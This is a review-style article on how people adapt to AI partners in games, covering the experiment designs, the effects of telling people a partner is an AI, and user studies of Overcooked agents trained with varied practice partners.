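# How people adapt to AI partners: evidence from multiplayer games

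## How games are used to study people playing with AI

People who work together adjust to one another by learning who tends to go first, what a gesture means and which promises to believe. Researchers study what happens to these adjustments when a program replaces one of the people, and they rely heavily on games, from two-button laboratory tasks to board games and video games. An AI partner, or agent, is a program that takes the place of a human player, either on the person's side or with partly opposed interests. It may follow a single fixed rule, or it may be a neural network or a chatbot.

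Researchers were using games to study how people play with computer programs before modern AI. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 economic experiments with "computer players", the earliest from the 1960s. In most of these, economists wanted to learn about people rather than the program, and they used a programmed opponent because it behaved the same way every time. Later researchers became interested in the program itself and kept much of the method.

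### What a game gives the researcher

In a game, the experimenter sets the payoffs beforehand, so researchers can measure how good an outcome is, whereas in an office nobody can say exactly what a better joint decision would have been worth. The computer also keeps a complete record of the game. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) presents software that stores the state of the game and every player's action at each step, so a researcher can see who did which part of the work as well as how much the pair scored.

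The larger gain is that researchers can control the partner. Suppose someone playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock far too often. Against another person, this could be a mistake or a shrewd response to an opponent who favours scissors, and both players may be changing their play as they go. The researcher can tell which it is when the opponent is a program with known habits. The same program can also play a hundred different people, or one person can play several programs in turn. March notes that tighter control makes the laboratory less like the settings where people will meet AI.

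### Three kinds of game

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for machines that cooperate, sorts games by how the players' interests line up. At one edge are games of pure conflict, where whatever one player gains goes with a loss for the other. The usual example is the zero-sum game, in which the payoffs in every cell add up to zero. In matching pennies, the person wins if the two coins match and the agent wins if they differ. (In each table the person's payoff comes first.)

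| | Agent: heads | Agent: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Person: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Adapting here means spotting a pattern in the agent's choices and hiding one's own.

At the opposite edge are games of pure common interest. A common-payoff game gives all players the same score, so the only problem is coordination. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, use a task in which two players each pull a lever, without consulting, and score only if both pull the same good one. When two levers are equally good, the game looks like this:

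| | Agent: lever 2 | Agent: lever 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: lever 2** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Person: lever 4** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The rules favour neither lever, so a pair that settles on lever 2 has formed a convention, a shared but arbitrary rule for what an action means or who does what.

Between the edges lie mixed-motive games, in which players gain by cooperating but each can also gain at the other's expense. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. These are the payoffs that Anwar and Georgalos (2026) used in *Playing Against the Machine*, an experiment with the language model GPT-5.2 in the second seat:

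| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Person defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

The person earns more in a given round by defecting either way, 7 points more if the agent cooperates and 17 more if it defects. But if both defect, each gets 17 points instead of the 30 they would each get if both cooperated.

How much it matters that an agent misjudges people depends on the kind of game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two small game trees in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the zero-sum game, the agent assumes the human will play optimally and expects 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff game, the agent again assumes optimal play and expects 8 points, but the human makes the same kind of mistake and both players get 1. An agent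 can therefore beat champions at Go without an accurate model of how people play, and still be a poor teammate.

### The main games

Overcooked is a video game about a busy kitchen, and Carroll and colleagues built the simplified version that researchers use. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and serve it, and both receive 20 points. They act at the same time and cannot talk, so the game isolates how people divide work and keep out of each other's way. In one of the five kitchens, neither cook can serve a soup alone.

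Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a limited number of hints about colour or number. Good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning, so researchers can use Hanabi to test whether people can learn what a particular partner means by a hint.

Researchers use the prisoner's dilemma to see whether a person cooperates with a machine or takes advantage of it. In the trust game, one player sends some money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver chooses how much to give back. The amount a person first sends to an agent shows how much they trust it before seeing it act, and the amounts they send later show how experience changes that trust.

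In alternating-offer bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, which usually shrinks with each refusal. Researchers use it to study what people demand of an agent and when they give way. March describes a 2002 experiment by Johnson and colleagues in which computer players bargained exactly as game theory prescribes. Their human opponents moved closer to this play but didn't fully match it, and they stayed closer when they later bargained with other people.

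Diplomacy is the richest of the six games. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, negotiating in private and then revealing their moves simultaneously. The rules don't require them to keep their promises. This lets researchers isolate belief by studying whom a player trusts, whom a player deceives, and what changes after a betrayal.

### How researchers make the other player

Self-play, which means training an agent only with or against copies of itself, has produced very strong players of competitive games. In common-payoff games, however, copies that learn together can develop a private code. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would guess. A person who plays with such an agent has to work out the code. Methods for zero-shot coordination, which means playing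 well with a partner the agent has never met, are designed to avoid this problem.

In behaviour cloning, researchers train a model on recordings of people to predict what the human did next in each situation, then let the model play by its own predictions. The clone can serve as the partner itself or as a human proxy, a model that stands in for real people when researchers train or test another agent. Carroll and colleagues used proxies for both training and testing, with about 16 recorded games per kitchen. They used half of the recordings to make a clone for the agent to practise with, and the other half to make a separate clone to test it on.

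A clone is limited by the recordings it is trained on. The Overcooked clones sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, until the researchers added a rule that made a stuck cook move at random. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation in a live auction*, trained clones on recordings of 206 pairs of people bidding in an auction where the loser also pays. Only 28 of those pairs had reached a truce that left both sides in profit. That was too few for the clones to learn to do the same, and people who faced them seldom reached a truce.

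A more serious limitation for studying adaptation is that these proxies do not learn from round to round. When Carroll and colleagues replaced the proxy with 60 real people, the agent that had practised with a clone still did better than the self-play agents, but its advantage shrank. They guess that people figured out the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the proxy could not do. This is plausible, but real people also differ from the proxy in other ways, and the clone predicted their play less accurately than the proxy's.

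### Four choices in every experiment

In each study, researchers choose who or what the partner really is, what participants are told about it, how many rounds they play and whether the agent learns. Results that look contradictory often come from experiments that differ in these choices.

The computer partners that people had to adapt to differed widely between studies. In around half of the studies that March reviewed, the computer followed an equilibrium strategy, meaning a best reply to opponents who are also playing their best replies. In others, it behaved as one fixed type of player, imitated recorded humans, or followed a formula such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Only 54 of the 90 studies compared play with and without computer players, so the rest cannot show how people would have treated a human in the computer's place.

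Studies differ just as much in what they tell people about their partners. Most of the studies in March's review explained the program's strategy in detail. By contrast, *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) used only the neutral word "partner" and made people paired with GPT-5 wait for a random interval beforehand, as if the system were finding them a match. Either approach on its own leaves an ambiguity. For example, if people play differently when told their partner is a machine, they may be reacting to its moves or to what they were told.

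Ferraz and Houf varied both what people were told about their opponent and who the opponent was. They gave each of 1,395 participants one of nine descriptions of the opponent, including "a human", "an AI" and "human or AI", and paired them with a person or one of two agents. They would not deceive participants, so they used only the 17 of 27 possible combinations in which the description was true. These were enough to estimate an information effect, the change in behaviour caused by what people read, separately from an opponent effect, the change caused by how the other player behaves.

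The number of rounds limits how much adaptation researchers can observe. In the Hanabi experiment in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), people played two games with each partner, which leaves little time for a convention to form. Ferraz and Houf ran 30 auctions per pair. In mixed-motive games, a known final round can also reduce cooperation, because players can defect in it without fear of retaliation. Expecting this, they have less reason to cooperate in the round before. Anwar and Georgalos avoided a known ending by giving every round a 0.80 chance of being followed by another, so the expected length was 1/(1 − 0.80) = 5 rounds. Each participant played seven such games.

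It can be hard to tell whether an agent learns, because an agent can respond to a person without learning anything. An agent that learns revises the rule it plays by. Tit-for-tat reacts to every move but never changes its rule, and Anwar and Georgalos found that it best described how GPT-5.2 played. The terminology does not help, because researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, as Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) found in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*. They classed 84% of the studies they examined as two-way adaptation, in which person and agent both adjust, but they had searched specifically for such studies, so the figure does not show how common two-way adaptation is.

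### What a rising score can mean

If a person's score with an agent climbs over ten rounds, researchers can't tell from the scores alone why it climbed. The person may be getting better at the game or learning this agent's habits, which is partner-specific adaptation. If the agent learns, it may also be adapting to the person.

Shih and colleagues use basketball to illustrate the difference between skill at a game and knowledge of a partner. A player can dribble on any team, but a hand signal for a pass works only with teammates who know it. Experimenters can separate the two by changing a player's partner and seeing what carries over, but few experiments include a change at the right moment. More often, researchers try to keep practice from skewing their results. In the user study for *NestRL* (2026), a method for training agents that adapt, 25 people first played practice rounds of Overcooked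 with simple rule-based agents. The Hanabi experimenters varied whether people played with the human or the two artificial partners first, so that practice would not always favour the same type of partner.

A simple subtraction helps in reading such results. It is a reading aid and not an established metric. Take the score with agent A after k rounds with A, and subtract the score with A after k rounds with a different partner, B:

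$$D_k = S(A \text{ after } k \text{ rounds with } A) - S(A \text{ after } k \text{ rounds with } B)$$

In an invented example, beginners serve 4 soups in their first round with A. One group practises with A for ten rounds and then serves 9. Another group practises with B for ten rounds and then serves 7 in its first round with A. So D₁₀ is 9 − 7 = 2 soups. Of the first group's improvement of 5 soups, about 3 came from knowing the game and 2 from knowing A. Without the second group, researchers might have attributed all 5 to adaptation to A.

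The subtraction overstates what the first group learned about A if B teaches bad habits. If B always circles the kitchen clockwise and A always goes the other way, the second group comes to A with the wrong habit. It then serves only 6 soups, and D₁₀ rises to 3 although the first group knows no more about A than before. Using several different partners instead of B makes this less likely. If A learns during the ten rounds, the first group's 9 soups also reflect what A has learned about the person. To estimate that effect, the researcher can restore A to its starting state before the final round. If the score drops to 8, about one soup came from A's learning. The estimate is rough because the person had grown used to A as it was before the reset.

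People can also adapt without any change in their score. McDonald and Gonzalez had 23 people play 20 rounds of Overcooked with a fixed self-play agent. The number of soups did not change significantly, while 18 separately recruited pairs of humans improved steadily. But according to the logs, the people who played with the agent delivered a growing share of the soups themselves. The researchers attribute the flat score to the agent's ability to do most of the work alone, which hid whatever the humans were learning. Nobody in the study switched to a different agent, so it is unclear whether people were adapting to this one or had simply found that they preferred delivering soup.

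## How the description of an AI player changes human behaviour

People can begin adapting to an AI partner before it makes a move, based on how the instructions describe it. Number-guessing games are the simplest demonstration. Players choose once and learn nothing about each other's choices until the experiment ends, so the description is the only information they have about the AI.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play one such game, the beauty contest. Three players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. A player who expects the other two to pick 50 should pick about 29. If the others are likely to reason the same way, the player should go lower, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero, the game's equilibrium. The number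 someone picks is therefore a rough guide to how much reasoning they expect from the others.

Students chose 29 on average against fellow students, and 23 when the instructions named the other two players as ChatGPT and Claude. The number of students who picked zero rose from three to 11. Six of those 11 said the models would be able to reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate, so that all three players would pick the same number and split the prize, even though the group would receive £3 in total whether or not they split it.

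Every student had played against people first, so some of the drop may reflect more time spent thinking about the game. Barak and Costa-Gomes checked this by leaving out the one session in which students played the human version before any similar game. The gap between the averages shrank to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The rise in zeros, from 5.6% to 16.7%, was borderline significant.

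The students had overestimated these models. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both picked 50. The students' mistake did not hurt their chances, because any number below 50 wins against two 50s. Even zero wins, because the target is then about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Later models err in the other direction. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, they overestimate how logically human players reason and lose by playing "too smart".

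The students may have taken the names "ChatGPT" and "Claude" mainly as a sign of clever opponents, so it isn't clear that they were reacting to machines as such. Barak and Costa-Gomes point to an earlier experiment in which people picked lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. *Strategizing with AI* (2025), the study behind the HSE announcement, also cites earlier evidence that opponents' sophistication affects the outcome of these games.

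### Separating the description from the opponent

In most games people also see how the opponent plays. Ferraz and Houf used an auction to separate the influence of the opponent's play from that of its description. Two players compete for a prize of 100 points. Each click raises a player's bid to 5 points above the highest bid so far, and the player who is behind can give up and end the round. Both then pay what they bid, but only the higher bidder gets the prize.

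This can lead players to bid more than the prize is worth. Suppose a person has bid 95 and the opponent 100. Giving up loses 95 points, while bidding 105 and winning loses only 5, so it is worth continuing. The opponent, now behind with 100, can make the same calculation. Over the 30 rounds, the median pair's average price was 50 points, but about one pair in seven averaged more than 100.

The opponent was a person, an agent that imitated people, or an agent that learned from the same recordings but gave extra weight to choices that had paid off. The instructions called the agents "an AI trained to imitate humans" and "an AI trained to play optimally", or simply "an AI". Some participants read exactly which opponent they had, some read that it was one of two types with equal probability, and some read only "an opponent". Written out in full, the equation that Ferraz and Houf estimated is:

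$$P = \alpha + \beta_1 F_{\text{imitate}} + \beta_2 F_{\text{optimal}} + \gamma_1 M_{\text{human}} + \gamma_2 M_{\text{imitate}} + \gamma_3 M_{\text{optimal}} + \gamma_4 M_{\text{AI}} + \varepsilon$$

Here P is a pair's average price. Each F term equals 1 if the participant faced that agent, and each M term equals 1 if the description mentioned that type of opponent as certain or possible; otherwise they equal 0. The β coefficients are opponent effects, and the γ coefficients are information effects. α is the price when people faced a human and the description said only "an opponent", and ε captures other differences between pairs. The researchers estimated effects on the median price because a few pairs with runaway bidding would have distorted the mean.

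They put α at 56.2 points. Since the prize is 100 points, each point in the table is also 1% of the prize.

| | Change in median price | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Description mentions a human | +6.7 | 1.0 to 12.3 |
| Description mentions an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 | −15.8 to −1.8 |
| Description mentions an AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 | includes zero |
| Description mentions "an AI" without detail | −3.2 | includes zero |
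| Opponent is the imitating agent | −9.3 | −17.0 to −1.7 |
| Opponent is the optimising agent | −9.3 | −15.6 to −3.0 |

If two people both read that they had an even chance of facing a human or an AI trained to play optimally, the equation predicts a median price of 56.2 + 6.7 − 8.8 = 54.1 for the one who faces a human and 54.1 − 9.3 = 44.8 for the one who faces the AI. Both read the same description, so the difference of 9.3 comes from the opponent. The calculation assumes that the effects can be added together, and that mentioning a human has the same effect whether the participant is sure of facing one or has only an even chance.

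Calling the machine "AI" without further description had no detectable effect, although the estimate of −3.2 does not rule out a modest one. Only the description that made the machine sound hard to beat lowered prices, which is consistent with the results of the guessing games.

The two effective descriptions changed how often players raised their own bid while already ahead. For the typical participant, these raises accounted for about half of what they added to the price. People who read that the opponent was or might be human made about 0.6 more of these raises per round, and people who read about an optimising machine made about 0.7 fewer. Neither description detectably changed how often people responded when they were behind. Ferraz and Houf suggest that people feel more competitive when the opponent might be human and see pushing against an optimal machine as futile, but they measured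 neither directly.

The description could change people's behaviour even if they didn't believe it afterwards. Of those who had read that their opponent was definitely human, 61% guessed after 30 rounds that it had been an AI. These guesses don't show what people believed while bidding.

The effect of the "human" description is less certain than the other. Its confidence interval nearly reaches zero, and the researchers ran each combination of description and possible opponents in a separate session. The 206 pairs who read that they were certain to face a human played before everyone else, because the researchers needed their bids to train the agents. If the people who signed up for that session happened to bid more aggressively, the difference would look like an effect of the description.

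### Why the agents lowered prices but left fewer pairs in profit

Both players finished the 30 rounds ahead in only 5.1% of pairs with an agent, compared with 14.9% of human pairs, even though lower prices should leave more money for both. The agents seldom took turns with a person at winning for a low price, because the recordings used to train them contained few such truces.

The agents also made a truce harder because they never gave up when they were only one step (5 points) behind. A person in the lead therefore could not win the round by waiting and had to raise their own bid again. People did this roughly ten more times per round than they did against human opponents. Part of this increase may be because the agents took longer to bid (a median of 1.07 seconds, against 0.68 for humans), which left people more time to click.

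The opponent effect is therefore specific to these two agents, which played much alike despite their different training. An agent built to take turns might have left more pairs in profit than human opponents did. Even with these agents, the effect changed during the session. In the first round the median price was about 75 points with an agent and 47 between two people, but by the third or fourth round it was lower with an agent than between two people. People may have learned how the agents played. The agents learned nothing from the person, but they too may have bid differently as the session went on, because their networks took the round number as an input.

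### What honesty about a bot can cost

Bidding less against a machine saves people money, but similar wariness in a cooperative setting can leave both sides worse off. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot. About half read the truth about their partner and the rest read the opposite. This deception allowed the experiment to include combinations that Ferraz and Houf had to leave out, such as a bot that people firmly believed to be human.

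The bot used a learning algorithm, S++, that rewards cooperation, tolerates some lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than humans did, mainly because cooperation between people declined over the 50 rounds while the bots kept it steady. Telling people that they were playing a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated this advantage. The researchers also gave 190 people a note explaining that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but they behaved much like people who had not seen it.

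In the first round, people who thought their partner was a bot cooperated about as often as the others. In the second round they cooperated less, and the difference was statistically significant. The gap persisted in the third round, when people responded less cooperatively to the same moves if they thought a bot had made them.

Some of the ten-point drop may have come from the bot itself. S++ lowers its target payoff when the other player defects, and a lower target makes it less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that this target fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. The description therefore made people defect more, which could then make the bot less cooperative. This feedback cannot occur with fixed agents, such as those in the auction.

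These results create a dilemma for anyone who runs a bot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a bot cannot ask someone's permission to pass as human, because asking reveals that it is a bot. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy that lets machines deceive them in some situations. Commenting on the study in Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt hoped instead that people would have a default right to know they are dealing with a bot in most situations, and at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

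Ferraz and Houf note that the European Union's AI Act now requires that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, but leaves open what else they should learn about it. In the auction, although every statement was true, median prices differed by 15.5 points depending on whether the description mentioned a human or an optimising machine.

The wording used to describe an AI player can also change how much people cooperate. In *Predicting the Machine* (2026), 794 people played a repeated public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a pot that benefits the whole group. People predicted AI players' choices less accurately than human players' choices, and they responded less to cooperative norms when playing with AI. In a follow-up with 314 people, describing the AI as intentional rather than mechanistic reduced the prediction errors and narrowed the gap in cooperation.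 The description did this by changing what people expected at the start, and it did not affect how they learned from later rounds. If an agent merely follows a simple formula, calling it intentional to encourage cooperation brings back the deception that disclosure was meant to end.

### Whether the cost is general

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found adverse effects across five games when ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of a real person, who still received the money. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% of participants cooperated when ChatGPT was deciding, compared with 56% when the person was. In the trust game, 62% trusted ChatGPT's decision and 74% trusted the person's. Participants made their choices for both cases side by side, which may have increased the difference.

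The largest recent test of the label alone is *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026). In it, 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a division. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but people made every decision and nobody knew their own label. In groups with both labels, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind offered an average of 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI" in their opening proposals.

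Most of the "AI" players' loss came from smaller shares in the final deals, and the rest came from exclusion. The gap showed little sign of closing over ten rounds. It was nearly the same whether the instructions described the AI as an independent agent or as a delegate acting for a person, so knowing that a human stood to gain did little to protect them, although Godazgar and colleagues could not rule out a small difference.

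Not every experiment finds a machine penalty, a drop in cooperation when people know that the other player is a machine. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one bot in a public goods game and labelled the bot either human or AI. Any effect of the label on contributions was smaller than 5 tokens out of 100, although the researchers chose that threshold after registering their plan. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the bot had contributed. Mutzner and colleagues think this is why the label made so little difference, but they did not test a version that showed individual contributions. Conversation may matter too. Anwar and Georgalos found no machine penalty when people could chat with GPT-5.2 in the prisoner's dilemma.

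Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, pooled 146 studies that compared human and artificial partners who performed equally well. People were less generous and helpful towards the artificial partners, but trusted them about as much and performed about as well on the task themselves. The researchers searched the literature in February 2024, so the result is weak evidence about people who are used to today's chatbots. On cooperation in particular, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes that research shows no consistent effect of AI.

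In these experiments, the effect of telling people that their partner is an AI varies with the situation. Disclosure most often reduces cooperation when people decide how well to treat a partner they can single out. This reduction can disappear when people can talk to the partner or see only what the group did.

Dvorak and colleagues also found that one form of openness did not lead people to treat their partner worse. Some participants knew that the other player could hand decisions to ChatGPT, but not whether this had happened. These participants expected it to be common, and players did hand over about 41% of these decisions. The participants still treated the unknown partner as well as others treated a known human. An operator whose bot makes every decision could not honestly give people the same description.

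## Learning to work with an AI partner in Overcooked

In the auctions and dilemmas above, people had to decide how hard to compete and how much to trust. In Overcooked, two cooks share one score, so neither gains by treating the other badly. They still have to work out, without talking, who fetches the onions, which way to walk around the kitchen and who steps aside.

In the version that Carroll and colleagues built, the three onions in a soup cook for 20 timesteps. A round of 400 timesteps lasts a minute, so the cooking takes only about three seconds. Pairs lose more time when they block each other or both go to fetch the same thing. The five original kitchens make this happen in different ways:

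| Kitchen | What the players have to work out |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | How to share a small space without colliding |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Which cook should fill the pots and which should serve, since each is closer to different things |
| Coordination Ring | Whether to circle the kitchen clockwise or anticlockwise |
| Forced Coordination | How to work through a counter, since one cook has the ingredients and the other has the pots |
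| Counter Circuit | Whether to carry onions all the way round or pass them over the counter |

The two small game trees described earlier show why such mix-ups matter so much to an agent. In both, the agent moves first and the human replies. The agent plans for the reply that is worst for it in the zero-sum tree, and for the reply that is best for both players in the common-payoff tree. If $u(a,h)$ is the agent's payoff when it plays $a$ and the human replies $h$, the two plans are:

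$$\text{zero-sum: } \max_a \min_h u(a,h) = 3 \qquad\qquad \text{common-payoff: } \max_a \max_h u(a,h) = 8$$

Since 3 is the minimum and 8 is the maximum, a human mistake can only help the agent at 3 and can only hurt both players at 8.

Carroll and colleagues give a kitchen example of the second case. One soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. Given where they are standing, the person should add the onion and the agent should serve the soup. But the person is heading for a plate. An agent that assumes its partner will play perfectly keeps heading for a plate too, and nobody adds the onion.

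### The first experiments

Carroll and colleagues first tested their agents with a proxy for a human player. One agent had trained by self-play, another in a group of three agents that played with one another, and a third with a model that imitated human play. They also tested the imitation model itself. As a benchmark, they trained one more agent with the same proxy used in the tests.

The self-play and group-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the clone. The clone-trained agent did much better with the proxy and came closer to the yardstick agent's score. The proxy's clumsiness can't explain the whole drop in the self-play and group-trained agents' scores, because the yardstick agent had the same partner and scored far higher.

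They also tried agents that plan ahead instead of learning from practice, but only in two kitchens because the calculations were slow. A planner that expected perfect play did badly with the proxy, mostly because the proxy moved much more slowly than the plan required. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did well, but one that used the clone, a close but inexact model, often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the round. A roughly correct model of people therefore helped an agent that had practised with it, but could harm the performance of one that used it to plan every move.

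In the user study, 60 people each played one round in each kitchen with one of the three trained agents. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its overall advantage over each of the other agents was statistically significant. In some kitchens, people scored more with it than pairs of people had scored together.

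The advantage was smaller than in the simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. Carroll and colleagues also point to weaknesses in the clone-trained agent. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, it had trained with a clone that was a poor model of people. From one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, it had learned to leave most of the hard work to the clone. The two sets of results also come from slightly different agents, because the researchers improved their training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations.

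Some participants watched the agent or got in its way instead of trying to cook. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these participants were testing where the agent would break because they knew it was an AI. They removed 41 such rounds, out of at most 300. With those rounds included, the clone-trained agent's advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Removing them makes sense in a study of teamwork, but people can also learn about a partner by getting in its way to see what it does.

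### Training agents with a wider range of partners

Agents that practise with a clone need recordings of people, which are expensive to collect. Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind avoided this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point. Because they never meet, they can settle on different conventions, such as opposite ways around the ring.
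2. Save each agent before it has learned anything, when it earns half of its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 practice partners, from useless to expert.
3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent to score as well as possible with all of them. The partners can't change, so the new agent has to learn to fit in with them.

Training with half-trained and untrained partners, as well as experts, made the agent much better at cooperating. With a human proxy, the full method produced an average of 10.6 soups per round, compared with 4.7 when the agent trained only with experts. With a partner that had learned nothing, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0, which suggests that an agent trained only with experts is of little use to a beginner.

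Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute rounds, with a new partner every round. People served significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with a self-play agent, a clone-trained agent or one trained in a group. Participants earned a 10-cent bonus for each soup served. The average bonus was $6.74, which works out to about 67 soups, or three to four per round.

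After every two rounds, people also said which of the two partners they preferred. They preferred Fictitious Co-Play to every alternative, although only narrowly to the clone-trained agent (p = 0.047). They preferred the clone-trained agent to the group-trained one, even though they served about the same number of soups with both.

The method can still fail when a person plays differently from the practice partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the quicker way to score, so all the practice partners make it. When a person decides to cook tomato soup instead, the agent ruins it, and the person has to give up their plan to get anything served.

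*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, a method meant to make practice partners differ in more useful ways. It builds a set of partners whose conventions clash. In the paper's user study, people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and CoMeDi was the only agent with which they scored higher. The self-play convention alone worked well in only half of the situations where conventions mattered.

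*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed set of partners with a generative model, which can produce partners that nobody trained individually. The model compresses each recorded game into 16 numbers that describe how the player behaved. Choosing new numbers gives a new partner, whose style may fall between two known ones. The method, called GAMMA, works with recordings of agents, people or both.

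Eighty people played one-minute rounds, each with a different one of nine agents. They played Counter Circuit and a harder version, Multi-strategy Counter, which has tomatoes as well as onions, so one wrong ingredient can spoil a soup. The table gives the average scores. In the "direct" columns, the agent practised with the original partners, and in the "GAMMA" columns, it practised with partners from a generative model. MEP is another way of making the partners in a pool behave differently from one another.

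| Source of practice partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi pool | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP pool | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP pool and human recordings | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

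GAMMA raised the score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, although not all of the gains were statistically significant. The best agent combined simulated partners with human recordings. In the paper's text, this agent's lead over the strongest competing methods is 60% and 43%, but the scores in the table work out to leads of 20% in Counter Circuit and 9% in Multi-strategy Counter. The 9% lead was not statistically significant.

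The table also shows the opposite of Strouse and colleagues' main result. In both kitchens, people scored far more with the agent that had practised directly with a clone of human play than with the Fictitious Co-Play agent. Liang and colleagues built the pool from eight self-play agents instead of 32, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a pool of eight still produced 9.1 soups per round in Strouse and colleagues' simulations, compared with 10.6 for 32. The kitchens and the learning algorithm also differed, so a method's rank in one user study is a weak guide to what people will experience in another.

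Even a large and varied set of partners may seldom include the ones that an agent handles worst. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added a second program that searches a generative model for difficult partners. Simply rewarding it for low scores would favour partners that sabotage the kitchen. The researchers instead rewarded it for regret, the difference between what a partner $P$ scores with a copy of itself and what it scores with the agent $C$:

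$$\text{Regret}(P, C) = V(P, P) - V(P, C)$$

Suppose a partner earns 100 points with its own copy and 40 with the agent. The regret is 60, so the agent has something to learn from this partner. A saboteur earns nothing with either, so its regret is zero and the search does not select it. The generative model also stays frozen during the search, so it cannot learn sabotage. The researchers call this method GOAT. In their study, 40 people played six rounds in the two hardest kitchens, with a different agent each time, and did best with GOAT.

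Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen, but suggested that a single agent trained on many kitchens might have to learn more general habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the kitchen and the partner during training. Their agent also learned to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which depends partly on what its partner does.

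Seventy-three people played one round of 200 timesteps with each of six agents, in either the Coordination Ring or the Counter Circuit kitchen. They scored highest with the new agent, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other five agents had trained in the one where they were tested. People also rated the new agent more adaptable and less frustrating than the others, and said it got in their way less.

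In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduce a new source of variety by penalising practice partners for entering certain situations, which forces the partners to find other ways of doing the job. This team also reports good results with human partners.

### What the human players did

Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners, almost all of which focus on covering the range of possible partners. Evidence about how people change their own play comes mostly from participants' comments, movement logs and the papers' discussion sections.

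Carroll and colleagues describe two situations in which people had to make room for agents trained without human data. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually went around in only one direction for a given part of the job. If a person came the other way, the two collided repeatedly until the person gave way. In Cramped Room, the agents always carried a finished soup along the same path, even if someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep the path clear. The researchers present these as informal observations and did not count how often they happened.

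People also took whichever job the agent left open. One participant in Strouse and colleagues' study wrote that a partner would sometimes stick to one role, such as filling the pot, which left the participant to plate and serve. This seemed to the participant "the most efficient way to work". Another moved more slowly than the agents and liked partners that let them hand over tomatoes and plates. A third described some partners as chaotic and "could not find a way to adapt to them".

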